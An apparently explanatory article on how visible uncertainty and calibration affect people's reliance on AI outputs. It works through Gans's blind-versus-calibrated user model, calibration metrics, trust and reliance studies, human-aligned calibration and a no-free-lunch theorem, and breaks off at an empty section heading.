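# Calibrated and blind users of AI: how visible uncertainty changes reliance on model outputs

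## Blind users, calibrated users and what calibration means

An AI system can be right about one question and wrong about another that looks much the same, so its users have to decide whether to rely on each answer. A *blind user* sees the answer but doesn't know how reliable that particular answer is. A *calibrated user* knows how reliable each answer is and relies only on those that are reliable enough. Computer scientists, economists and psychologists have studied how much better the calibrated user does, and what it takes for real people to behave like one.

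Suppose a model predicts wheat yield from the amount of nitrogen a farmer spreads. Its *known data points*, the cases for which it has the correct answer, are measured yields at 20, 30 and 80 kilograms per hectare, and it estimates other yields from these. A farmer asks about 28 and 55 kilograms, and the model returns 5.1 and 6.4 tonnes. Given as single numbers, the two predictions look equally reliable. The model could instead draw a curve through the three measured points with an *uncertainty band* around it, a range that should contain the true yield with a stated probability, such as 90%. The band is narrow at each measurement and widens between them. At 28 kilograms, close to a measurement, it runs from 4.7 to 5.5 tonnes. At 55, in the middle of the gap between 30 and 80, it runs from 5.3 to 7.5. A farmer who needs to know the yield to within half a tonne can use the prediction for 28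 kilograms but should run a field trial before relying on the one for 55.

The band should also widen beyond the outermost data points. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates this with a network that has learned one stretch of a sine wave. Outside that stretch, its predictions are wrong and the band widens accordingly.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses the terms "blind" and "calibrated" in an economic model of AI adoption. In this model, the blind user knows the system's benchmark scores but not its *local reliability*, which is how likely the system is to be right, or how close it is likely to be, on the task at hand.

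### Three things that can be calibrated

The word "calibrated" applies to the model's probabilities, to the display and to the user's trust, and it is easy to run these together.

*Model calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. A *confidence score* is a stated probability that an answer is correct. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it scores at 80% are right. For numerical predictions, the test is coverage, which means that nine in ten of the 90% bands should contain the true value. A model is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident if its confidence falls short. Valdenegro-Toro points out that checking calibration requires a set of predictions, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

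A display is calibrated if what it shows the user matches the model's probabilities. An interface can leave the number out, or round it up to "high confidence". Leaving it out also affects users, because people tend to read an unhedged statement as confident, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025). For language models, the display is often the wording itself. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that this wording should follow the model's internal uncertainty, so that a confident phrase means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again.

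A user's trust is calibrated if it matches what the system can do. None of the three kinds of calibration guarantees the others. One farmer may ignore a good uncertainty band, while another may be a calibrated user without seeing any band, having learned over many harvests when to doubt the model.

### Expected calibration error and what it misses

The usual summary of model calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The procedure in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) is to sort a model's n predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the predictions:

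ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Perfect calibration gives zero.

Suppose a model answers 60 easy questions with 95% accuracy and 40 hard ones with 50% accuracy, for a total of 57 + 20 = 77 correct answers. If it attaches 95% confidence to the easy answers and 80% to the hard ones, the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero in the easy bin and 0.30 in the hard bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12.

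A person who is right 70% of the time on every question, easy or hard, would get 70 right working alone. Always relying on the model would give 77. Relying on it for the easy questions and on their own judgement for the hard ones would give 57 + 28 = 85. The eight extra correct answers come from the person being able to tell which questions suit the model.

A confidence label could supply that information, but good calibration alone does not ensure that it will. If all 100 answers are labelled "77%", the label is perfectly calibrated, since 77% of them are right, but it does not help the user choose between them. Valdenegro-Toro calls this a degenerate case and gives a counterpart for numerical predictions, in which a model always predicts the average of the data with an enormous band around it. Such a band contains too many of the true values to be strictly calibrated. A band of fixed width,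 tuned to contain exactly 90% of the true values, would be calibrated but would still not show which predictions are more reliable.

The 77% label lacks *discrimination*, the ability of a confidence signal to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Ties count as half a win. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. It rewards both calibration and discrimination, as *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) notes. The table applies all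 three measures to the example. Its last column assumes that the person takes each label at face value and follows the model whenever the label is above 70%.

| Label on easy answers | Label on hard answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 85 |
| 95% | 80% | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 77 |
| 77% | 77% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 77 |

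The labels of 95% and 80% rank the answers as well as the true ones do, but a reader who takes them literally will overestimate the accuracy of answers to the hard questions. An engineer can fix this by rescaling the scores, or the user can learn that "80%" on this system means a 50% chance of being correct. Rescaling cannot make the uniform 77% label separate easy questions from hard ones, because every answer has the same score.

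Real confidence signals usually fall in between. For factual questions to language models, Yona and colleagues find published AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulate a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has well-calibrated confidence with an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean also withholding 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them.

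### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is an attitude, while *reliance* is a behaviour, meaning whether a person follows, adjusts, checks or rejects an output. The distinction draws heavily on *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that grew out of work on autopilots and industrial control. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the situation leaves that person uncertain and vulnerable. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it, since an operator may trust an automatic controller and still be too busy to switch it on.

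People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See call these failures by the older terms misuse and disuse. AI researchers mostly use the terms *overreliance*, following the system when it is wrong, and *underreliance*, rejecting it when it is right.

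Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between a person's level of trust and the system's capability. Trust that exceeds the capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system (functional specificity) or moment (temporal specificity). A driver whose trust in lane-keeping software drops when snow covers the road markings has high temporal specificity.

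Calibrated trust is not enough to make a calibrated user. Someone who knows that the model in the example is right 77% of the time, and trusts it to that degree on every question, is well calibrated on average. But their trust has no resolution, because it stays at 77% while the model's accuracy ranges from 50% to 95%. They score 77, the same as the uniform 77% label.

*Appropriate reliance* is harder to define. The term commonly means following the AI when it is correct and not when it is incorrect, a definition that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) draws from a review of 22 experiments. This works for scoring finished trials, but it asks too much of a person who does not yet know the answer. The user who scores 85 in the example still follows three wrong answers on the easy questions. On the hard ones, if the user's mistakes are unrelated to the model's,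 the user will get about six questions wrong that the model got right. The common definition counts all of these roughly nine cases as failures of reliance, though nobody with the same information could have chosen better.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore judge reliance by expected results. They define the appropriate level of reliance as how often a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would side with the AI when the human's own answer and the AI's differ. A real person can fall short by siding with the AI too often or too rarely, which they call reliance loss, or by siding with it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. The second is easy to overlook because a user who follows the model on 60 questions picked at random relies on it as often as the one who picks the 60 easy questions,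 but gets about 74 right instead of 85. On this view, which suits the calibrated user better, appropriate reliance means following the system only where that improves the expected result. Where it does also depends on the user's *own information*, which is anything they know about the case that is not available to the model.

### How studies measure reliance

In most experiments, participants answer a question, then see the AI's advice and may revise their answer. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this two-step design, because having the first answer lets researchers see how much participants relied on the advice.

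The simplest measure is *agreement*, the share of final answers that match the advice. It overstates reliance, since people often agree with a system without relying on it. If the questions in the example were all yes-or-no and the person's mistakes were unrelated to the model's, a person who never looked at the model would still agree with it about 61 times in 100. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) concludes that no one can infer reliance from a trial where the first answer and the advice coincide. *Switching* avoids this problem by counting how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. For numerical estimates, the equivalent is *weight of advice*, the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. A farmer who first guesses 5 tonnes, sees a prediction of 6 and settles on 5.5 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

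Agreement and switching rates don't measure whether people were right to follow the advice. Final accuracy, which 16 of the 22 studies report, comes closer, but it can rise just because people follow a mostly correct system more often. Many recent studies therefore separate trials by whether the person's first answer and the advice were correct. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch when their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their first answer when it was correct and the advice was wrong. Separating the trials can change how a result is interpreted. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of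 the time) than without (40.0%), so the gain isn't evidence that they got better at spotting errors.

Researchers can also record *checking*, which includes opening the sources, asking follow-up questions and verifying a claim elsewhere. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that heavy reliance with little checking may be a warning sign even when the other measures look fine. They also doubt that the two-step scheme works for conversations with language models, where there may be no first answer to compare with and a user can accept only part of a reply.

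Many studies also ask participants how much they trust the system, but a higher rating is weak evidence of better reliance. Suppose both the user who ignored the model and the selective user in the example come to trust it more and start following it every time. Both would give higher trust ratings, but the first user's score would rise from 70 to 77 while the selective user's would fall from 85 to 77.

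An experiment with dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found a similar pattern. Trust explained only 5.8% of the variance in how far the doctors moved towards the AI's advice. Doctors with more trust were more likely to switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer, but less likely to keep a correct first answer when the advice was wrong. Trust ratings can also miss an improvement in reliance. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, one group used an aid that became more reliable and another used one that became less reliable. Both groups adjusted their use of the advice to match, but the trust they reported did not change. The rating questions may be part of the problem. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked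 418 people in Britain to rate AI assessments of skin lesions for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy, and the participants could hardly tell the three apart.

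## What seeing the uncertainty is worth in theory

A calibrated user's advantage depends on how uneven the AI's reliability is and how serious its errors are. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calculates the advantage in a deliberately simple model, where a task is a point on a line and its correct answer is a number, much as each quantity of nitrogen has a yield in the wheat example.

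### Known points and the gaps between them

Along the line, the correct answer follows a Brownian motion, a path made up of tiny random steps. The difference between the answers at two points is normally distributed, with a variance equal to the distance between the points. Neighbouring tasks therefore have similar answers, and the further apart two tasks are, the less knowing one answer helps in predicting the other.

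The AI has the correct answers at some known data points, which lie at random along the line with an average density of λ per unit of length (a Poisson process). For a task in between, it draws a straight line between the two nearest known answers and takes its prediction from that, which is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. If the neighbouring known points are a and b, the true answer at x varies around the prediction with variance

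σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

This variance is zero at each known point and rises to a quarter of the gap's length in the middle. The wheat bands closely match these proportions. At 28 kilograms, between the measurements at 20 and 30, the formula gives 8 × 2 / 10 = 1.6. At 55, between 30 and 80, it gives 25 × 25 / 50 = 12.5. A band's width grows with the square root of the variance, so the second band should be about 2.8 times as wide as the first. The bands were 0.8 and 2.2 tonnes wide, a ratio of 2.75.

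A user who relies on the AI for a task gets an expected payoff of 1 − σ²/q, where σ² is the variance of the AI's error, and a user who does without it gets 0. Payoffs are scaled so that a perfect answer gives 1. The *tolerance for error*, q, is the variance at which the AI is no better than the alternative, and it is small when the stakes are high. If a correct answer is worth B, the alternative is worth B₀, and each unit of squared error reduces an answer's value by c, then q = (B − B₀)/c.

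### Why users meet more error than the average gap suggests

Gans explains what a blind user faces by describing a bridge whose pylons are the known points. Its spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, and the planks sag most in the middle of the long ones. The average span is 5 metres, but someone at a random place on the bridge is on a long span 80% of the time, so the average span they stand on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*.

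The effect is larger when the known points are scattered randomly. The gaps then have an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. The probability that a random task falls in a given gap is proportional to the gap's length x, so the gap around a random task has density λ²xe^(−λx) and mean 2/λ. The mean doubles because the expected distance from the task to the next known point is 1/λ, and so is the expected distance back to the previous one.

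Within a gap of length X the average variance is X/6, so the average over all tasks is (2/λ)/6 = 1/(3λ). A blind user has to treat every task alike and expects a payoff of 1 − 1/(3λq) from relying on the AI. This equals 1 − 1/R, where R = 3λq is the user's tolerance divided by the AI's average variance. The blind user should adopt the AI only if R is at least 1. The same AI can have an R of 2 for one user and 0.5 for another who tolerates only a quarter as much error.

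A benchmark can mislead the blind user if it takes one question from each gap. It then gives long and short gaps equal weight, so its average variance is only 1/(6λ), half the average that users face. On the bridge, with q = 1, this benchmark would give an average variance of 5/6, which implies that blind reliance gains 0.17 per task. But the average variance for someone using the bridge is 6.8/6 = 1.13, so blind reliance loses 0.13 per task, and a blind user who knows this refuses the AI.

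### What the calibrated user gains

The calibrated user sees σ² for each task and relies on the AI wherever it is no greater than q. On the bridge, again with q = 1, this user relies on the AI everywhere on a 2-metre span, because the variance there never exceeds 0.5. On an 8-metre span the variance peaks at 2, so the user relies on the AI only within 1.17 metres of each pylon. Together, these stretches make up 4.34 metres in every 10, or 43% of tasks. Counting tasks done without the AI as zero, the average gain is 0.24 per task, compared with zero for the blind user of the same AI.

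Gans describes a user who sees only the length of each gap, and who crosses the short gaps and avoids the long ones. This user relies on the AI for 20% of tasks and gains 0.13. Finer information is worth more, since also showing the position within the gap raises the gain to 0.24.

What someone loses by relying on every task, compared with a calibrated user, is the *cost of blindness*:

E[(σ² − q)₊] / q

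The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Where the variance is below q, both users rely on the AI and do equally well. Where it is above q, the blind user loses σ²/q − 1 and the calibrated user loses nothing. The blind user's average loss therefore depends on how often the variance exceeds q, and by how much. On the bridge, the variance exceeds q for 57% of tasks, and the loss on those tasks averages two-thirds, so the average over all tasks is 0.377. This is the difference between the calibrated user's 0.244 and the blind user's −0.133.

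For randomly scattered points, Gans solves the expectation exactly:

Cost of blindness = (2/9) e^(−2R/3) [R K₀(2R/3) + (3 − R) K₁(2R/3)]

Here K₀ and K₁ are modified Bessel functions, which shrink roughly exponentially as R grows. The calibrated user's payoff is 1 − 1/R plus the loss from blindness. The table's last column compares the calibrated user with a blind user who can refuse the AI.

| R | Relying on every task | Blind user, free to refuse | Calibrated user | Share of tasks on which the calibrated user relies | Value of seeing the uncertainty |
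|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.18 | 35% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 61% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% | 0.05 |

Users who see the uncertainty rely more on a weak AI and less on a strong one. At R = 0.5, the blind user never relies on the AI, while the calibrated user relies on it for about a third of tasks. At R = 2, the blind user relies on it for every task, and the calibrated user for all but 12%. Both changes are improvements, but counting how often people use the AI would not show that.

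For someone who is free to refuse the AI, seeing the uncertainty is worth most at R = 1, where the AI is only just good enough to use blind. There it adds an average of a third of a perfect answer's value per task. For someone who relies on the AI for every task, Gans proves that the benefit falls steadily as R rises, so it is greatest when the AI is weakest. At R = 0.5, that person loses 1.00 per task and would gain 1.18 from seeing the uncertainty. A worker whose employer insists on the tool may be in this position.

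Whether finding out the AI's reliability is worth the effort also depends on the comparison. In Gans's model, checking every task beats blind reliance as long as a check costs less than the cost of blindness, which is 1.18 per task at R = 0.5. But any check that costs more than 0.18 leaves the worker worse off than someone who never uses the AI.

### When the AI improves

A better AI has more known points, which raises λ and therefore R. When R rises from 0.5 to 1, the calibrated user gains 0.16. The blind user gains nothing, because they refuse the AI below the threshold of R = 1 and get no benefit from using it at the threshold. Visible uncertainty and a better AI are complements in this range, because the display lets the user benefit from improvements that don't help a blind user. When R rises from 1 to 2, the blind user gains 0.50 and the calibrated user only 0.22. Visible uncertainty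 and a better AI are substitutes above the threshold, because the calibrated user was already avoiding many of the errors that the improvement removes.

The bridge shows the same pattern. If engineers shorten every span by a tenth, to 1.8 and 7.2 metres, blind reliance still loses 0.02 per task, so the blind user still refuses to rely on the AI. The calibrated user's gain rises from 0.24 to 0.26. Halving the original spans to 1 and 4 metres keeps the variance from ever exceeding 1, so both users rely on the AI everywhere and gain 0.43. The display is then worth nothing at q = 1, though it would still matter to someone with a lower tolerance. With random gaps, which have no maximum length, the display always keeps some value.

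Halving the spans leaves them just as uneven, so a random task still lands on a long one 80% of the time. Developers can also make coverage more even, for example by collecting data where the AI has the least. In general, the average variance that users face is (1 + CV²)/(6λ), where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. CV is 0 for evenly spaced points, 0.6 for the bridge and 1 for random points. If the engineers keep the same number of pylons but space them 5 metres apart, blind reliance gains 0.17 per task instead of losing 0.13. The calibrated user still gains 0.24, so uneven coverage hurts only blind users in this example.

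Many AI systems also have a slower reasoning mode, which a blind user can switch on for every task. Gans models reasoning as a second, independent estimate that the user pays for each time. Suppose that on the original bridge this estimate has a variance of 1. If it costs 0.2 per task, a blind user who always pays for it gains 0.33, while a calibrated user, who pays only where σ² is above 0.56, gains 0.36. If it costs 0.4, the gains are 0.13 and 0.25. Using reasoning on every task can therefore replace most of the value of seeing the uncertainty when reasoning is cheap, but when it is expensive, it still helps to know which tasks need it.

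### How much depends on the assumptions

The calibrated user in this world sees the true variance. The AI can calculate it exactly because its model of the world, a Brownian motion with certain known points, is correct. A real system has to estimate its own uncertainty and may get it wrong. Users can also learn from experience where an AI is reliable, but Gans treats that as a separate and often slow process.

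Gans loosens the assumption by giving the user a noisy signal, s = σ² + ν, where ν is a random error with variance τ². The user relies on the AI when the expected variance given the signal, E[σ² | s], is no greater than q. This user's results approach those of the calibrated user as τ² approaches zero, and those of the blind user as τ² grows without limit and the signal becomes useless.

A simpler signal shows how quickly errors can reduce the value of seeing uncertainty. In this example, each point of the original bridge has a light that should be green where σ² is at most 1 and red elsewhere. Following the light gains 0.24 per task if it is always correct, 0.18 if it is correct 90% of the time at every point, and 0.12 if it is correct 80% of the time. At 60% the light is worthless, because the losses at the wrongly green points slightly outweigh the gains at the rightly green ones.

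Someone who took the colours at face value would lose 0.04 per task with a light that was correct 55% of the time. An ideal user would ignore that light, refuse the AI and be no worse off than before. Gans's users are all ideal in this sense. They know how noisy the signal is and allow for it, so information can never harm them. The theoretical value of a display is therefore an upper limit on what real people can get from it, and people who misread it can end up worse off than if they had refused the AI.

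In the model, the alternative to the AI is also the same for every task. In practice, a farmer may know one field well and another hardly at all. A better alternative raises B₀ and so lowers the tolerance. With B = 10, B₀ = 6 and c = 4, the tolerance is 1. If the farmer's own estimate for a familiar field is worth 8, the tolerance for that field falls to 0.5. A prediction with a variance of 0.8 is then good enough for the unfamiliar field but too uncertain for the familiar one, even though the uncertainty band is the same for both.

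In the basic payoff, losses are proportional to the variance, which understates them where large errors are disproportionately harmful, as they often are in law or medicine. Gans therefore subtracts a further φ(σ²/q)² from the payoff. With φ = 0.5, relying on the AI everywhere on the original bridge loses 1.00 per task instead of 0.13. The calibrated user cuts back from 43% of tasks to 36% but still gains 0.21, down from 0.24. Being able to decline the worst tasks matters more when large errors do more harm.

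### From one user's tasks to an organisation's

A later version of the paper, Gans's *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, puts less emphasis on blind and calibrated users and concentrates on organisations that choose an AI system by its public benchmark scores. Each organisation has its own mix of tasks, which may differ from the benchmark's. In the earlier version, long gaps always made users' experience worse than the results of a benchmark with one question per gap. In the later version, an organisation's losses exceed the benchmark's exactly when the tasks it uses the system for most are those the system handles worst.

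Suppose a benchmark has the same mix as the example in the previous section, where the model scored 77 by getting 95% of 60 easy questions and half of 40 hard ones right. A firm whose work is 20% easy and 80% hard would get only 59 out of 100 right if it relied on the model for every question, fewer than the 70 its staff get right on their own. If the developer publishes accuracy by category, the firm can work this out before buying. It can also use the model for only the easy questions and have its staff answer the hard ones, which would give 19 + 56 = 75.

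Gans recommends reporting scores by category, and analyses when an organisation should audit its own mix of tasks before committing to a system and when it should verify outputs afterwards. Category scores make a blind organisation partly calibrated, but it still can't tell which of the hard questions the model will get wrong.

### Whether current AI is uneven in this way

A display of reliability is useful mainly when AI systems make more errors on some tasks than on others, and the best recent models still do, even on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, for example how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that differ in names, wording or layout. Every model answered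 every question six times. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models got wrong, so the results exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use, but they are more informative about the pattern of the failures.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then tested how often a model answered all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each. The top five did so for 85.8% of families on average, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, for 92.4%. Part of the drop occurs because 16 answers give 16 chances to fail. But if errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The actual rate is much higher because errors are concentrated on particular questions, which makes local reliability worth knowing.

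However, the holes are narrower than the gaps in Gans's model, where reliability changes gradually, so a task next to an unreliable one is usually unreliable too. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants. Gemini 4 Carbon got whole families of four questions right 80.5% of the time, against the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four were unrelated. For the top 12 models, most families with any failure had failures on just one question, while the model got the other three right on all six tries. A display based on how closely a task resembles one the AI has handled correctly would miss many of these errors. But variants that look alike to a person may be very different for the model.

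Different models often fail on the same variant, so the narrow holes are not random. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. That question accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three together produced 11, so asking a second AI would have been a poor check on it. Asking the same AI again helps with only some errors. On average, about half of the shortfall in whole-family scores came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. In Gans's model, the AI always gives the same prediction for the same task, so the model leaves out errors that vary from one try to the next.

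It is easier to learn how reliable an AI is on a broad category than on a single question. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon got 97.5% of families completely right in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only 69.9% in vision. With low effort the figures were 55.1% and 66.8%, so extra reasoning added 42.4 percentage points in the first category and 3.1 in the second. This conflicts with Gans's model, in which the benefit of reasoning depends only on how uncertain the AI was to begin with. A user deciding when to pay for more reasoning needs to know what kind of error is likely as well as how likely it is.

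People's own sense of difficulty is a bad guide to these categories. Kelly and colleagues had volunteers answer the original questions, including many that did not make the final exam. The volunteers did best on vision, where the models do worst, and human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64 across 19 types of question. Questions that all four human testers solved were no easier for the models than those that only three solved.

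The wording of the wrong answers often gave no warning either. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative answer on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. The researchers did not count how often correct answers contained the same hedges, so even Anthropic's higher rate may not help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

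## When the user knows things the model does not

In Gans's basic model, users see only the AI's answer and its uncertainty. Professionals usually know something else about the case. Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance that applicants will repay a loan, and the bank wants to lend whenever repayment is more likely than not. The model assigns a 60% chance to each applicant in a group where half are salaried employees, of whom 90% repay, and half are seasonal workers, of whom 30% do. The application form doesn't include job type, so 60% is the correct probability given the model's data. The loan officer has met the applicants and can tell which are salaried. Approving the whole group would be the right decision 60% of the time, while approving the salaried employees and rejecting the seasonal workers would be right 80% of the time.

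To do this, the officer needs to know both rates, but the screen shows only their average. An officer who only senses that seasonal workers are riskier knows to lower the 60% for them, but not by how much. Seasonal workers should still get their loans if 55% of them repaid.

### When a better score should count against an applicant

Sometimes even the direction of the adjustment is hard to guess. Suppose the model relies on recent income, which for seasonal workers is highest just before their work stops. It gives some applicants 40% and others 60%, and the four groups below are equal in size.

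| Share who repay | Model gives 40% | Model gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal workers | 60% | 30% |
| Salaried employees | 20% | 90% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, because the repayment rates in each column average to its score. The officer is also right to have more confidence in salaried employees, 55% of whom repay overall, compared with 45% of seasonal workers. The best policy is to approve salaried employees who score 60% and seasonal workers who score 40%, which is right 75% of the time. Few officers would discover this policy, because it means treating a higher score as a reason to reject a seasonal worker.

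Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that there are infinitely many situations like this. They assume that a rational user is *monotone*, so someone who approves a loan when both they and the model are 70% confident would also approve it if both were 80% confident. In the example, the best monotone policy is to approve only salaried employees who score 60%, and it is right 70% of the time. Such losses can occur even if the model is perfectly calibrated, and even if it gives the true probability for everything it can observe. Its probabilities are correct on average over all the user's levels of confidence, but they may be wrong at each level. An officer who had the whole table would break the monotone rule, so "rational" here means rational for someone who has only the two confidence levels and common sense to work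 from.

A condition called *human alignment* removes the problem. It requires that, for any two groups of cases A and B, if the model and the person are both at least as confident about B as about A, the outcome is at least as common in B. In the example, alignment is poor because the repayment rate is 40 percentage points higher among seasonal workers who score 40% than among salaried employees with the same score.

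Approximate alignment allows violations of up to α, after setting aside at most a fraction α/2 of the cases at each level of the person's confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that some monotone policy then comes close to the best possible one:

Shortfall ≤ α × [u(1,1) − u(0,1) + (3/2)(u(0,0) − u(1,0))]

Here u(t, y) is the value of decision t (1 for approving) when the outcome is y (1 for repayment). If right decisions are worth 1 and wrong ones 0, the shortfall is at most 2.5α. An α of 0.02 would therefore mean at most five fewer right decisions in 100, and perfect alignment would mean no shortfall. The theorem guarantees that a good monotone policy exists, but users still have to find it.

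A developer can achieve alignment through *multicalibration*, which here means calibrating the model separately at each level of the user's own confidence. The bank would ask the officer for a first judgement, look up past applicants with the same judgement and a similar score, and display the share who repaid. In the example, the screen would show 90%, 30%, 20% or 60%, and an officer who approved everyone above 50% would be right 75% of the time.

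### A card game that varied alignment

In data from four real decision tasks, people made better decisions where the classifier's confidence was more closely aligned with their own, but the tasks also differed in other ways. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, therefore varied alignment within a single task, an online card game with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. Each correct guess won a point worth £0.12, and each wrong guess lost one.

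To make the AI calibrated, the researchers made two piles for each probability it could give, one with a share of red above that probability and the other with a share below it by the same amount. As with the two kinds of loan applicant, only the participants had the information needed to tell the piles apart.

One group saw a fair sample of the cards. A second saw samples that exaggerated how far the pile differed from the AI's probability of red. A third saw samples biased towards the AI's probability, with extra black cards when the pile was redder than that probability and extra red cards when it was less red. Among piles with the same AI probability, participants in the third group tended to be more confident of red when red was less likely. A fourth group saw the same misleading samples as the third, but with AI probabilities that the researchers had multicalibrated using data from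 302 other players.

| Cards shown | Participants | Largest alignment error | ECE of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 99 | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Tilted away from the AI's number | 100 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Tilted towards the AI's number | 102 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Tilted towards it, AI multicalibrated | 100 | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The main measure was how often the final guess was the pile's majority colour. When their first guess was the minority colour, participants in the two well-aligned groups switched to the majority colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the third group. The third group's AI had the lowest expected calibration error of the three, so model calibration did not predict how useful the AI would be. Multicalibration improved the results by only about 2 points for both good and bad first guesses, and the evidence for bad first guesses was weak.

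The theorem explains little of the 15-point gap, because the best monotone policy would have scored almost the same in every group. Participants with a poorly aligned AI must therefore have fallen further short of what was possible. The tilted cards also misled people in more rounds than the fair ones. The researchers allowed for this by comparing rounds with equally good first guesses, but that may not remove the whole difference.

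### Why no fixed rule is safe

Multicalibration needs records of what users thought before they saw the model's output. A fixed rule for combining the user's and the model's probabilities that the answer is yes would be simpler, such as averaging them or following whichever is more confident. But Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that any such rule can make judgments less accurate.

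| | Model gives 60% | Model gives 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Person gives 60% | 10 cases, all no | 15 cases, all yes |
| Person gives 20% | 15 cases, all yes | 60 cases, all no |

The user and the model are both perfectly calibrated. Each assigns a 60% probability of yes to 25 cases, of which 15 are yes, and 20% to the other 75, of which 15 are yes. Working alone, either would get 75 right. Following the more confident of the two, or averaging their probabilities, means answering no whenever they disagree, which gets only 60 right. Someone who had the table of outcomes for each pair of probabilities would answer yes exactly when the two disagree and get all 100 right, but neither set of probabilities reveals that rule.

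The theorem covers two or more predictors with calibrated probabilities, and any fixed rule that turns those probabilities into a yes or a no. Peng and colleagues call a rule *reliable* if it is never less accurate than the worst predictor, whatever the cases are like. This is a weak requirement, since collaboration is meant to beat the best predictor. Yet, with one real exception, every reliable rule follows the same predictor each time. The proof takes a rule that sometimes departs from each predictor, constructs cases in which each departure is a mistake, and combines those cases into a single set on which the rule is less accurate than every predictor.

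The exception is a calibrated prediction of 0% or 100%, which is always right, so nothing the other party knows could change it. A prediction of 95% is sometimes wrong, and those few cases may be the ones where the other party disagrees. One safe arrangement is therefore to let either the person or the model decide, and have the other overrule a decision only when certain it is wrong.

The theorem does not apply to other forms of collaboration that use information it leaves out. A majority vote can be more accurate than each of its voters if their errors are independent, but nobody can guarantee independence between a person and a model that look at the same evidence. The alternative is to record the person's predictions, the model's predictions and the outcomes together, and learn from these records whom to follow in which cases. Without such information, averaging may still work well on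 a particular task. The theorem is about the worst case, and shows only that users can't tell from calibration whether averaging works on their task.

### Radiologists and overlapping evidence

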